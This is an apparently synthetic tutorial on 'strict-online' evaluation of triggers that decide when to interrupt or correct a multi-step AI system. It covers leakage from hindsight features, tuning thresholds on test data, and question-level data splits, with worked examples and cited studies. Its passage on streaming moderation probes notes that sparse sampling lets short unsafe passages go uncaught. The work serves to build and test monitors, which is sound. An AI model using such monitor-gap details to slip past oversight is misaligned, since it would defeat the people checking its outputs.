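# Strict-online evaluation of intervention triggers

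## What a trigger is and what the protocol requires

An AI system that works through a task in many steps can go wrong long before it finishes, and its operators may want to intervene while the task can still be saved. A trigger is a rule that uses the system's current state to decide whether to intervene now. The intervention can be an instruction to check the work so far, a correction from a stronger model, a pause, or a handover to a person. Strict-online evaluation tests triggers so that the results hold for the system in use. A trigger may use only information available when it decides, the developer fixes its threshold before seeing the test data, and the results are counted over whole held-out cases.

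Triggers exist because calling a stronger model or a person takes time and money, and an interruption can spoil work that was going well. A rescue is an attempt that the intervention turns from failure to success, and damage is the reverse. Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding*, had small language models write solutions to school arithmetic problems and called on a larger model for short corrective passages. With passages of at most eight tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), the calls rescued 11.8% of one small model's answers and damaged 9.0%. With passages of up to 96 tokens, they rescued 42.5% and damaged 1.5%. Selective intervention means intervening only where a trigger fires, in the hope of keeping the rescues without the damage.

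### The firing rule

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 500 questions eight times each, taking 40 steps per attempt. An attempt is one complete run on one question, and a step is a point within the attempt at which the trigger may fire. The evaluation has 4,000 attempts and 160,000 steps but only 500 samples, because the question is the independent unit. The developer assigns 250 questions to training, 100 to development and 150 to testing, and keeps all eight attempts at a question in the same split.

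After each step a small program computes a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the risk that the attempt will end in a wrong answer. When the score reaches a threshold, the system tells the model to check its work, and the model carries on from there. Write H_t for the prefix, meaning everything the model has received and produced up to step t, s for the score and θ for the threshold. The trigger fires at step

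τ = min { t : s(H_t) ≥ θ },

the first step at which the score is at or above the threshold. Suppose θ is 0.7 and the score runs 0.31, 0.55, 0.74 over steps 10 to 12, having stayed low before. The trigger fires at step 12. It makes no difference that the score might have fallen back to 0.2 at step 13. If the score never reaches 0.7, the attempt runs to its end untouched.

Working triggers add details to this rule. Trivedi and colleagues use the same inequality, but by default their trigger makes no calls in the first 16 tokens, waits at least 8 tokens between calls and makes at most three calls per attempt. In *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the score is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) that grows as signs of reliance on a stereotype appear in successive steps. This sum is still a function of the prefix, so the rule does not change. The paper also gives an example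 of why timing should depend on the attempt. In that example, a fixed schedule never intervened because the model finished before the scheduled point.

An operating point is a fixed threshold together with the rates it produces. Suppose 360 of the 1,200 test attempts end in a wrong answer, and with θ at 0.7 the trigger fires in 216 of those and in 84 of the 840 that end in a correct answer. The detection rate is then 60%, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and the intervention rate is 25% (300 of 1,200 attempts). These rates can come from a replay evaluation, which scores the trigger on recorded attempts in which it never acted. A replay cannot show what the 300 checks would have done, because everything after the firing step would have gone differently. Measuring their effect requires a live evaluation, with the trigger and its intervention switched on. It also needs a matched random control,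 which runs the same number of checks at randomly chosen points, to show what the trigger's choice of points adds.

### The condition against looking ahead

A trigger is online if its decision at step t depends only on H_t. If two attempts have the same first 12 steps, the trigger must make the same 12 decisions in both, even if the attempts end differently. Anyone can test this on recorded data by deleting everything after step 12, recomputing the score and comparing it with the original. If the score changes, it depended on data from after step 12.

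In mathematical terms, the decision must be measurable with respect to past information. For each step t, let F_t be the collection of all yes-or-no questions that someone could answer with certainty from the prefix H_t. F_12 includes "Has the model contradicted itself by step 12?" but not "Will the final answer be wrong?" The decision at step t is measurable with respect to F_t if "Does the trigger fire at step t?" is in F_t. The rule "fire at the first step where the score reaches 0.7" meets this condition, but "fire at the step where the score is highest" does not, since at step 12 nobody knows whether the score will be higher at step 13. A time τ that meets the condition at every step is called a stopping time.

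The condition comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that make a decision each round and learn the outcome only afterwards. Hu (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*, applies it to a forecaster that weights several experts and must fix the weights before seeing that round's losses. Hu distinguishes decision-time information from update-time information. The losses of round t may affect the weights for the next round, but they cannot change the weights already played. Triggers need the same distinction. The outcome of an attempt may be used to improve the trigger for later attempts, but not to make decisions within the same attempt.

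The information a trigger may use also depends on when in the step it decides. In the running example, the score is computed after the model has written step t, so H_t includes that step. A trigger that has to stop a payment or a file deletion must decide before the action runs, so it may use the proposed action but not its result.

The same condition applies outside AI, to early warnings about students. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) requires a prediction made on day 14 of a course to depend only on records dated day 14 or earlier. It also requires developers to remove later records before computing totals and averages. If they count a student's clicks over the whole course and then filter by date, the "day 14" table will include clicks from after day 14.

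The mathematics does not account for computing time. A score may be a function of the prefix and still be useless if it takes two minutes to compute and the model starts its next step in two seconds. The anti-money-laundering system in *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), for instance, has 200 milliseconds for each decision. An online-available feature is therefore a quantity that the system can compute from the prefix, within the time allowed, at the step where the trigger must decide. A hindsight feature depends on information from after that step, such as the final length or the final answer.

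### The three requirements

A trigger can score very well on a test and still be useless in practice. Each requirement of the protocol rules out one way this can happen.

Every feature must be available when the trigger acts. Suppose the developer of the running example builds the score from the model's average confidence over the whole attempt. On recorded attempts, this may separate failures from successes well. At step 12 of a live attempt, 28 of the 40 steps have not happened yet, and the best available substitute is the average so far, which is a different quantity and usually a weaker predictor. Trivedi and colleagues measured how much weaker using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing attempt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For one small model on arithmetic problems, the AUC was 0.60 after 16 tokens, 0.82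 after 128 and 0.86 on the complete attempt. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the same model's figures were 0.50, 0.58 and 0.78. On the harder set, a trigger that has to act within the first 128 tokens is therefore barely better than guessing, even though the 0.78 for complete attempts suggests a useful one. Trivedi and colleagues treat the figure at 128 tokens as the operational one, although their abstract gives only the 0.86.

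*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, cites a hospital example of the same failure. A tool for predicting sepsis from the US company Epic used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the input partly reflects the diagnosis the tool is supposed to predict.

The developer must also choose the threshold, and every other setting, on training and development data. The development set is labelled data kept separate from the training and test sets for this purpose. If the developer instead tries 50 thresholds on the 150 test questions and reports the best accuracy, that result will partly reflect chance features of those questions that new questions won't share. In deployment, there are no labels to tune on. The inflation can be substantial. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found that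 choosing among model configurations by their test performance raised AUC by 0.040 on average, though only on tabular data.

Some published trigger results have this problem too. For each length of corrective passage, Trivedi and colleagues report as their main accuracy the best result over the thresholds they tested. They also report their fixed-schedule baseline at its best setting, which makes the comparison between the two fairer than either number on its own. But one small model's accuracy ranged from 73% to 90% across the thresholds, so someone who had to choose a threshold in advance could get well below 90%.

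Finally, the results must come from held-out samples, and the sample must be the unit of counting. If the developer pools all 4,000 attempts and randomly assigns half to the training data, about 99 in 100 of the test attempts will have at least one other attempt at the same question in the training data. The score can then learn which questions the model tends to get wrong and get excellent test results without detecting any sign of trouble in the reasoning. What it has learned won't help with new questions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe the same problem in a study of tissue images, which had different observations of the same patient in its training and test sets although its claim concerned new patients. Even with a clean split, an error bar computed from the example's 48,000 test steps as separate observations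 would be far too narrow, because the steps come from only 150 questions and attempts at one question tend to fail together.

### Where the ideas come from

All three failures are forms of leakage, which is the use of information during fitting, selection or evaluation that would not be available in the intended use. The standard reference, *Leakage in Data Mining* by Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, defines it as the introduction of information about the target "which should not be legitimately available to mine from". The problem was already known, and the paper's abstract quotes an earlier judgment that leakage is one of the top ten data mining mistakes and cites then-recent public competitions affected by it. The paper contributed a general definition and a remedy. The journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), calls this remedy a "learn-predict separation".

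Kapoor and Narayanan later collected 22 papers from 17 fields that documented leakage, affecting 294 studies, and regarded the count as a lower bound. By mid-2024, according to Roth, their running survey had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. They looked most closely at civil war prediction, where complex models had seemed far better than decades-old statistical ones. Correcting the errors removed the advantage. Three headings of their taxonomy correspond to the requirements above: illegitimate features, the lack of a clean separation between training and test data, and dependence between training and test samples. They stress that judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the field. For triggers the judgement is often easier, because it depends in large part on when the feature comes into existence.

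No source found so far defines "strict-online" as a standard term for evaluating triggers. Hu uses "strict-online protocol", but for weighting experts. Other fields have their own names for the timing rule. *KONTOGRAPH* uses "point-in-time correctness", and Lê and colleagues use "temporal validity". *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of student dropout, sets a "Value of Observation Time", after which no information may enter the model. Some early models in that study were implausibly perfect because they used two administrative variables created only after the outcome, which the boundary excludes. Because the terms vary, the word "online" in a paper doesn't guarantee that any of the three requirements is met, and the reader has to check each one separately.

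### What hindsight is still good for

The protocol allows hindsight in training, which depends on it. The developer labels each training attempt by its final answer, which nobody knew at step 12, and fits the score to those labels. The protocol prohibits hindsight in what the trigger reads when it acts and in what the developer consults when choosing and testing the trigger.

Completed attempts are also well suited to diagnosis. Trivedi and colleagues altered the small model's text at various positions and found that early alterations changed the final output most often. These changes may not be corrections, so the experiment measures influence but gives little evidence of benefit. Still, it gives developers good reason to worry about a score that becomes reliable only near the end of an attempt. Deliberate leakage can be useful too. Lê and colleagues ran leaky versions of their own models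 alongside the clean ones to measure how much the forbidden information inflates the results.

Hindsight can also set an upper bound, through an oracle trigger that is given the outcomes solely to estimate how much there is to gain. Suppose that in the running example an oracle orders a check at step 10 in each of the 360 test attempts that would otherwise fail, and that the check rescues a quarter of them. With 90 rescues and no damage, accuracy rises from 70% to 77.5%. No real trigger that orders the same check at the same step can be expected to do better, so a developer who needs 80% should look for a better intervention before spending months on the score. The bound applies only to that check at that step, and it doesn't predict what a real trigger will achieve. Hu's benchmark is a similar reference point. It is the best sequence of experts with a limited number of switches, worked out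 after the fact and used to measure a forecaster that never sees it.

A score that would be hindsight for a trigger is legitimate when the decision falls after the attempt has ended, because the whole attempt is then the prefix. Trivedi and colleagues used their failure predictor at that point to send finished but doubtful answers to the larger model for a fresh solution. With one pair of models, this reached 87.8% accuracy, against 88.8% for intervening midway, a gap well inside the sampling error for the 200 questions they report. For that pair, the high AUC on complete attempts was the right number to quote for the decision at the end, but not for the trigger.

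## Deciding which features exist when the trigger must act

The file of a finished 40-step attempt contains the text of step 12 along with the final answer, the grader's verdict and the average confidence over all steps. The file does not show which of these existed at step 12. To work this out, the developer fixes the moment when the trigger must decide, finds out when each data source delivers its data, and classifies every candidate feature by whether a live trigger could have had it by then.

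### The decision point

The decision point is the last moment when the intervention can still work. In the running example, suppose the model takes three seconds to write a step and waits two seconds before starting the next. The trigger then has two seconds after step t to request a check.

Developers often use the time attached to the label instead, because the data already contain it. Epic's sepsis tool, which used antibiotics as an input, shows how this can affect a result. The tool estimates a patient's risk every 20 minutes, and evaluations of such models normally counted predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. But doctors often act before then, and a warning that comes after they have acted is of little use to them. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the model on 77,582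 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They moved the cut-off earlier in two stages, and took orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that doctors had begun to act.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis stays flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
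| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital. The middle row is a less fair test than it looks, because it includes many predictions that came too late. In 85% of the sepsis stays, doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

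The AUC of 0.47 depends on which order sets the cut-off, and orders are only a proxy for suspicion. The AUC was 0.53 with the cut-off at the blood culture alone and 0.61 at fluids alone. Kamran and colleagues used each stay's highest score before the cut-off. An earlier cut-off leaves the model less data and fewer chances to produce a high score, which may have lowered the AUC where doctors treated patients early. The data come from one hospital, and Epic disputed the findings. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published on its positive effect on patients. An effect on patients is a different measurement from the AUC, so both findings could be true.

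In a separate survey, *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, a widely used definition. Trigger developers face the same problem when annotators mark the step at which an attempt first became visibly wrong. If they mark step 20, and a check can only help before the model has built on its mistake, a trigger that fires at step 20 is late even though it matches the label exactly.

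### A timeline for each data source

A record can have three different times: when the event happened, when the system wrote the record, and when the trigger could first have used it. Only the last determines whether a feature exists when the trigger must act, and systems often don't log it.

The Open University dataset used by Lê and colleagues records the day a student submitted an assignment but not the day the grade was released. Their protocol, LEAP, excludes a field with no recorded release date unless the developer states an assumption about when it became visible. They assumed that grades were visible on the day of submission, and they describe this as a choice for the dataset, not part of the protocol. How much the assumption matters depends on the day. In their gradient-boosting model, the total number of clicks had the greatest weight on day 7 (an importance of about 0.57), but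 by day 56 the average grade did (about 0.62). The late results therefore depend on an assumption that no timestamp in the data can confirm. For example, a grade for work submitted on day 54 and marked on day 65 would count as known on day 56.

Agent logs can have the same defect. If the log stores a tool call and its result in one row, stamped with the time of the call, a filter on that timestamp will include the result at moments before the tool had returned it. The developer has to split the row or stamp it with the time the result came back.

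Song, Li and Liu (2026) use a good format for recording features in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*. While a model is still reasoning, they estimate the probability that its final answer will be correct. For each family of features, they list the part of the prefix it uses, how they compute it, which questions they fitted it on and what information it needs at test time. A record for a trigger also needs the time at which the value arrives. The inventory below records these details for the running example. It includes only features that fail, each with something the developer could use instead.

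| Candidate feature at step t | Why a live trigger can't use it | Online substitute | What the substitute costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final length T | The attempt hasn't ended | Steps so far | No information about how much is left |
| Relative position t/T | It contains T | t divided by the step limit | Misleading for attempts that stop early |
| Highest or mean score of the attempt | It includes later steps | Highest or mean score so far | Noisier in the first steps |
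| Final answer | The model hasn't given it | A provisional answer, requested in a side copy of the attempt | A short extra generation at each decision |
| A judge model's rating of the full output | The output is incomplete | The same judge, reading the prefix | A judge call per decision, with less evidence |
| Agreement with the other seven attempts | In use there is only one attempt | Agreement among continuations sampled from the prefix | Several times the computation |
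| A slow judge's rating of step t | It arrives after the deadline | Its rating of an earlier step, or a small fast classifier | Stale or less accurate scores |
| A field that the labelling process wrote | That process doesn't run in use | A signal that the live system produces itself | Lost accuracy, sometimes most of it |
| Confidence relative to the attempt's mean | The mean includes later steps | Confidence relative to a training average | No adjustment for the individual attempt |

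### Features that need the future

Final length and final answer are easy to recognise as hindsight. Other features are harder to judge because the same formula can be legitimate in one system and not in another. Every attempt in the running example has 40 steps by design, so t/40 is known in advance. If the model could stop whenever it had an answer, dividing t by the actual length would leak information into the score about how close the attempt was to its end. It might also leak how hard the question was, since hard questions tend to produce long attempts.

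Relative position can also enter through the evaluation, even when the score doesn't use it. Song and colleagues report AUC by the fraction of the attempt completed. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, one of their trackers had an AUC of 0.500 at 5%, 0.586 at 25%, 0.733 at 75% and 0.786 at the end. Each estimate uses only the prefix, and the curve fairly describes how evidence builds up. But a live trigger can't be set to act at 25%, because the attempt's final length isn't known yet. A developer who needs a figure for deployment should measure at fixed numbers of steps or tokens, as Trivedi and colleagues did. Short attempts then drop out at the later points, so the figures for step 10 and step 30 may describe different mixtures of questions.

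The highest score of an attempt has a legitimate use and an illegitimate one. A trigger fires at some point in an attempt exactly when the attempt's highest score reaches the threshold:

τ ≤ T if and only if max { s(H_t) : 1 ≤ t ≤ T } ≥ θ.

A developer can therefore count detections by taking the maximum score over each recorded attempt, as long as every s(H_t) was computed only from its own prefix. The score at step 12, for example, can't use the attempt's maximum as an input, because that maximum may come from a later step. Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, prefer the maximum because it matches a rule that stops a response the first time a score crosses a threshold. The count should end at the last step at which the intervention could still help, or it will include alarms that came too late.

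Smoothing is harder to spot, because smoothed scores look like a sequence of running estimates. The method of Song and colleagues makes the difference clear. They assume that at each step the attempt is in one of two hidden states, high or low reliability, and update the probability of the high state as evidence comes in. Let p be the probability of the high state after the previous step, and let a and b be the chances of moving from high to low and from low to high. Before looking at the new step, the estimate is

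m = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p).

If the new observation has likelihood h in the high state and l in the low state, the updated estimate is

p′ = hm / (hm + l(1 − m)).

Suppose p is 0.80 after step 11, a and b are both 0.1, and the model corrects itself in 20% of steps in the high state and 50% of steps in the low one. Then m is 0.74. If the model corrects itself in step 12, the new estimate, which uses only information available at that step, is 0.148/0.278, or about 0.53.

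A smoother estimates the state at step 12 from all 40 observations. It multiplies the estimate above by a term that contains the likelihoods of steps 13 to 40, and if those steps go badly, the value for step 12 might be 0.1. That value depends on evidence from after step 12, although on a graph it looks like an early warning. The Viterbi algorithm also uses later evidence, because it finds the most probable sequence of states for a whole attempt. Song and colleagues run both only as offline diagnostics. The gap between the smoothed and the running estimates shows how much of the evidence was still to come.

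Hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a model computes internally for each token, may or may not be valid features, depending on how they are extracted. A language model that writes from left to right computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so a developer may extract the vector from a finished attempt and still have a valid feature. The feature is invalid if the developer averages vectors over a window that runs past step t, or passes the finished text through a second model that reads in both directions. Song and colleagues require that no vector from a future token enters the observation.

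### Features that arrive too late

Some quantities depend only on the prefix but take too long to compute. Li and Xue measured this for systems that watch a language model's output for unsafe content. Their detector is a probe, a small classifier whose input is the hidden states the model has already computed. They compared it with two guard models (separate language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe) on 1,000 human-labeled responses. One guard works during generation and the other needs the completed response. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe responses caught.

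| Detector | Added delay | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | about 0.1 ms | 0.50 at the default threshold, 0.795 after tuning |
| Guard working during generation | 40–54 ms | about 0.85 |
| Guard working on the completed response | 0.45–0.60 s | about 0.85 |

The decision point determines which of these delays are too long. In the running example, the two seconds between steps are long enough for any of them, provided the slow guard can produce a useful result from incomplete text. In a chat service that shows each word as the model produces it, a result that arrives half a second after the response ends is too late, because the user has already received all of it. The probe is the least accurate of the three, and its 0.795 depends on a threshold tuned to the task, but it can act between words.

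Running a feature less often also saves time. When Li and Xue ran the probe on every second token instead of every token, F1 changed by at most one point on all three of their benchmarks. Running it on every fifth token lowered F1 by three to six points. On every hundredth token, the probe caught only 19% to 27% of the unsafe responses because it skipped short unsafe passages.

In the running example, a judge model might need eight seconds to rate a step. Its rating of step 12 would arrive too late for the decisions after steps 12 and 13, but in time for the one after step 14. The developer can use the rating as a feature that is always two steps old, and should delay it by two steps in the recorded data as well. Alternatively, the developer can pause the monitored model until each rating arrives. This adds six seconds to every step, or four minutes to an attempt that would otherwise take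 a little over three. Pausing can still make sense if the trigger rarely uses the judge, for instance only when a score that takes less time to compute is already high.

The trigger cannot use a feature that compares several attempts at the same question, because in use the model answers each question once. Song and colleagues exclude multiple completed samples from their monitor for this reason. In the running example, the recorded data contain eight attempts at every question, and such a feature will do very well on them because if seven attempts agree and one differs, the odd one is probably wrong.

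The live counterpart is to sample several continuations from the current prefix and measure how well their answers agree. Eight continuations from step 12, each with 28 steps to go, total 224 steps, or 5.6 full attempts, for a single decision. Even in parallel, they would take 84 seconds at three seconds a step, far beyond the deadline. Song and colleagues sampled continuations to check their estimates, but scored each one against the correct answer, which no deployed trigger has. Eight samples also give only a rough estimate. If half of all possible continuations would succeed, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), about 18 percentage points.

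A quantity too slow to use at step t can still serve as a training target. The developer computes it offline for the training prefixes, then fits a fast model to predict it from what is available at step t. Li and Xue trained their probe this way, using a guard model's labels as targets. The fast model will usually be less accurate than the quantity it imitates, and the developer must report the fast model's accuracy because the trigger will use that model.

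### Features written by the labelling process

A field with an early timestamp and a value of reasonable size can still reveal the label, because the process that made the labels also wrote the field. This is a particular danger in synthetic benchmarks, where a program inserts a fault and records what it did.

Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, document such a case in their own dataset. They created 1,918 altered traces by taking records of simulated household tasks and inserting a disturbance at a known step, for example by moving an object that the agent would need later or by forbidding an action. The models had to identify the affected layer of the system, the responsible actor, the cause and the step at which the trouble began. The program that inserted the disturbance also filled in one of the input fields, the "realized state delta", from that step onward, so the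 first non-empty entry nearly always revealed when the trouble began. Zuniga and colleagues ran the evaluation on 289 held-out traces, with the field present (the "leaky" run) and with it set to zero (the "honest" run). Macro-F1 is F1 averaged over the possible categories.

| What the model had to identify | Measure | Leaky | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected layer | macro-F1 | 0.82 | 0.706 |
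| Responsible actor | macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.848 |
| Cause | macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.414 |
| Starting step | exactly right | 98% | 21.8% |
| Starting step | mean error in steps | 0.06 | 8.39 |

The field's effect varied widely across tasks. It made no apparent difference to identifying the responsible actor, but without it the model lost almost all of its apparent ability to identify the starting step, which is the closest of these tasks to what a trigger does. Simpler recurrent networks did somewhat better than the model in the table without the field, and the best of them had a mean error of about four steps.

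Even the honest run evaluates diagnosis of completed traces, not a trigger. The study's neural models process each trace in both directions or attend to all of it at once, so an estimate for step 12 can draw on step 30. There may also be a second leak, which the honest run didn't remove. According to the paper, the field naming who acted at each step takes a different value where the program inserted a disturbance, and this field stayed among the inputs. That could explain why the score for the responsible actor hardly changed. The field can't mark the starting step perfectly, or the honest run would have found that step more often, but a separate run without it would be worthwhile.

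In the running example, the equivalent might be a count of annotators' comments on each step, or a flag that the grading script adds to attempts it could not parse. The developer should identify which program or person writes each field, and remove the field if that writer will not be at work when the trigger is in use. Sometimes the live system can produce a related signal. For example, a parser that checks the format of each step as the model writes it could replace the grader's flag, although it would catch fewer problems.

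### Normalisation that used later data

Developers often rescale a feature before using it, and the constants they use can depend on later steps. Suppose two attempts both show a confidence of 0.80 at each of the first 12 steps. In one, it stays at 0.80 to the end and the answer is right. In the other, it drops to 0.40 from step 13 onwards and the answer is wrong. The raw confidence is a valid online feature, and it doesn't distinguish the two attempts at step 12. But if the developer subtracts each attempt's mean confidence, which isn't known until the attempt ends, the first attempt has a value of 0 at step 12 and the second, with a mean of 0.52, has a value of 0.28. A trigger that fires on values above 0.1 would then catch the failure at step 1.

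Subtracting the average over training attempts avoids the problem, but then the feature no longer adjusts for questions on which the model is unsure throughout. Subtracting the mean so far adjusts for them, but that mean is unstable at first, so the trigger may have to wait several steps before it can fire. The constants also have to come from training questions alone. Lê and colleagues list scaling fitted on the full dataset as a common leak, because it can carry information from the test data and from later dates.

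### Testing the classification

A developer can misread their own code, so the classification needs tests. LEAP's rule that filtering comes before any calculation makes the most common errors difficult to commit. Lê and colleagues write R_i for all records of student i and apply a filter F_t that keeps only the records dated t or earlier. The features x_i at time t must then have the form

x_i(t) = φ(F_t(R_i)), where F_t(R_i) = { r in R_i : time(r) ≤ t }.

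The function φ does all the joining, counting and averaging, and it never receives a record later than the time the trigger must act. If there are several tables, the developer filters each one before φ joins them.

The developer can run the truncation test described earlier on every feature in existing code, using, say, 50 training attempts and five steps in each. A feature fails if its values on the full and truncated files differ by more than rounding error. For example, at step 12 of a 40-step attempt, code that divides the step number by the actual length fails because it gives 12/40 on the full file and 12/12 on the truncated one. Code that divides by a fixed limit of 40 passes because it gives 12/40 both times.

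Truncation can miss a feature that reads later data from another source, such as a table of final answers stored by question. An alteration test checks for this. The developer keeps the first t steps and replaces everything later, including the final answer, the label and any entries in other tables, with material from another attempt. The features up to step t must not change. Some replacements should be longer than the original and some shorter, because a feature that depends on the attempt's total length would not change if the lengths were equal. Passing is evidence, but not proof, that the features don't use later data, because the code may use it only in rare cases that the sample didn't include.

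The developer can test the parts of a score separately. Song and colleagues prove that their running estimate depends only on the past if each observation comes from its own prefix and every fitted quantity was fixed before testing. The proof goes step by step, because each update combines the previous estimate with one new observation and fixed constants. So the combined score is safe if every input passes and the constants are frozen, but one unsafe input removes the guarantee for everything built on it.

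LEAP adds a provenance check, which records what the code actually accessed. For student i, cut-off t and each group of features g, the program stores the latest timestamp among the records it used:

P_{i,g}(t) = max { time(r) : r was accessed to compute group g }.

It then checks that P_{i,g}(t) ≤ t and halts if this is false. Unlike a truncation test on a sample, this check covers every case in every run. But it relies on recorded timestamps, so it would miss grades used before their release, because their release dates were not recorded.

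Lê and colleagues deliberately built leaky models on data from 32,593 enrolments, and the results show how much score inflation these controls prevent. A random forest (an average over many decision trees) predicting on day 7 whether a student would pass had an AUC of 0.715 under the strict rules. Its AUC rose to 0.967 with all the leaks and to 0.962 with only the leak of later submissions and grades, so that one source accounts for nearly all of the inflation. The best strict model on day 56, with seven more weeks of data, reached only 0.860, so an early score above the best strict late score is a good reason to look for a leak.

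None of these timing tests would catch the TRACE field, because it sits in the record of the correct step. To check such a field, the developer removes it, refits the score and compares the results. Zuniga and colleagues also built a rule that used only the suspect field, to show how much of the leaky result it could reproduce. A drop in performance after removal helps the developer decide which fields to trace back to their source, but it does not prove a leak, since removing a useful, legitimate feature also causes a drop.

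Lateness has to be measured on the live system under realistic load. The slowest cases matter more than the average, because a feature that usually takes one second but occasionally takes four will sometimes miss a two-second deadline. The trigger needs a rule for those cases, such as using the last available value, and the replay on recorded attempts has to apply the same rule as often as the live system does.

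### When a whole-run feature is allowed

Whole-run features are legitimate when the decision comes after the attempt has ended. A system that can finish an attempt, review it and start again may therefore use them, but the developer has to count the resources used in the abandoned attempt.

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu et al., 2025) tested both arrangements on simulated household tasks with ambiguous instructions. The paper trained a model to estimate the chance of success from any state of the task, and used the estimates to decide which tasks to hand to a stronger agent. In one arrangement, the decision used the first five steps, and the stronger agent took over any task it was given from the sixth. In the other, the original agent finished the task, and if the estimates had been poor, the stronger agent started it again from the beginning. The thresholds were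 set on validation data at two levels, 10% and 30%, with tasks handed over more readily at the higher level. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of steps per task that the stronger agent took.

| Original agent and level | Decision after five steps | Finish, then restart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 10% | 28%, 1.4 steps | 45%, 4.1 steps |
| GPT-4o-mini, 30% | 50%, 4.5 steps | 53%, 5.3 steps |
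| Fine-tuned Llama, 10% | 38%, 0.6 steps | 35%, 1.5 steps |
| Fine-tuned Llama, 30% | 38%, 3.5 steps | 50%, 3.8 steps |

The last row is a fairer comparison than the first because the amounts of help are close. Waiting gained 12 points there, or about five of the 40 test tasks. The first row also seems to favour waiting, but the restarts used almost three times as much help. The 3-point difference for GPT-4o-mini at the higher level is a single task. The results are consistent with a benefit from seeing the whole run, but they are too few to estimate its size.

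They also leave out some of the steps used. The figures for help count the stronger agent's steps, but the paper's table has no separate column for the steps the original agent spent on runs that the system then discarded. In the running example, suppose the system restarts 300 of the 1,200 test attempts after they finish. That adds 12,000 steps and raises the average from 40 steps per attempt to 50, before any extra charge for a stronger model. Users also wait about twice as long for those 300 attempts.

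Some tasks can't be restarted from the same state. A simulator can be reset, and a mathematics problem is the same on the second try, but an agent that has sent a payment or deleted a file has changed the starting conditions for the next attempt. For such tasks, a feature that needs the whole run remains a hindsight feature, regardless of the developer's budget.

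## Splitting the data so that no sample is on both sides

A feature can be available at every step and still do well on a test for the wrong reason. In the running example, the text of step 12 contains the question's names, numbers and topic, which can be enough to identify it as a question from the training data. The developer therefore keeps everything from one question on the same side of the split.

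### Why attempts at one question resemble each other

The eight attempts at a question start from the same text, and the model often works through it in a similar way. Their outcomes are also related, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose the model fails 90% of its attempts at 100 hard questions and 15% at the other 400, which makes 30% overall. If one attempt at a question fails, another attempt at the same question has a 60% chance of failing, twice the overall rate. Steps from one attempt are even more alike. The prefix at step 13 contains the prefix at step 12, and both have the same label, since the label comes from the final answer.

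The measure that most studies use rewards a classifier for recognising hard questions. Earlier sections called it AUC, which is short for AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area under it is the chance that a failing attempt outscores a successful one, with ties counted as half:

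AUROC = P(s_fail > s_success) + ½ P(s_fail = s_success).

If two failing attempts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three successful ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failing attempt has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

A classifier that has memorised the 100 hard questions could give every step of every attempt at them a score of 1, and everything else a score of 0. Since 60% of failing attempts and about 3% of successful ones are at hard questions, its AUROC would be 0.79, although it uses no information about how an attempt is going. On new questions, which it has not memorised, its AUROC would fall to 0.5. Memorising questions can raise AUROC this much because AUROC mostly compares attempts at different questions. The 360 failing and 840 successful test attempts in the running example form 302,400 pairs, and in at most 1,980 of them are both attempts at the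 same question.

### How often a random split leaks

Suppose the developer ignores the questions and randomly assigns half of the 4,000 attempts to training, a fifth to development and the rest to testing. Each test attempt has seven siblings, meaning other attempts at the same question. With m attempts per question and a share f of the data in training, the chance that a test attempt has at least one sibling in training is about

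1 − (1 − f)^(m−1).

For m = 8 and f = 0.5, 99.2% of test attempts (about 1,191 of 1,200) have at least one sibling in training, and the average test attempt has 3.5. All but about two of the 500 questions end up on more than one side. The share of test attempts with a sibling in training is still 87.5% with four attempts per question, and 50% with two. If the developer instead assigns individual steps at random, each test step has 319 other steps from the same question, and the chance that none of them is in training is practically zero.

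### Published results that changed with the split

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper that had split its data this way. The task was to tell from a language model's hidden states which of two replies a person had preferred. For each pair, the earlier version took the difference Δ between the vectors for the preferred and rejected replies, made two rows from it (Δ with a positive label and −Δ with a negative one), and then split the rows at random. The probe's score is w·Δ with no constant term. Since w·(−Δ) = −w·Δ, a probe that has fitted one row of a pair automatically gets the other right. Accuracy was 84.5% with the random split and 56.5% with a split by pair, where guessing gives 50%.

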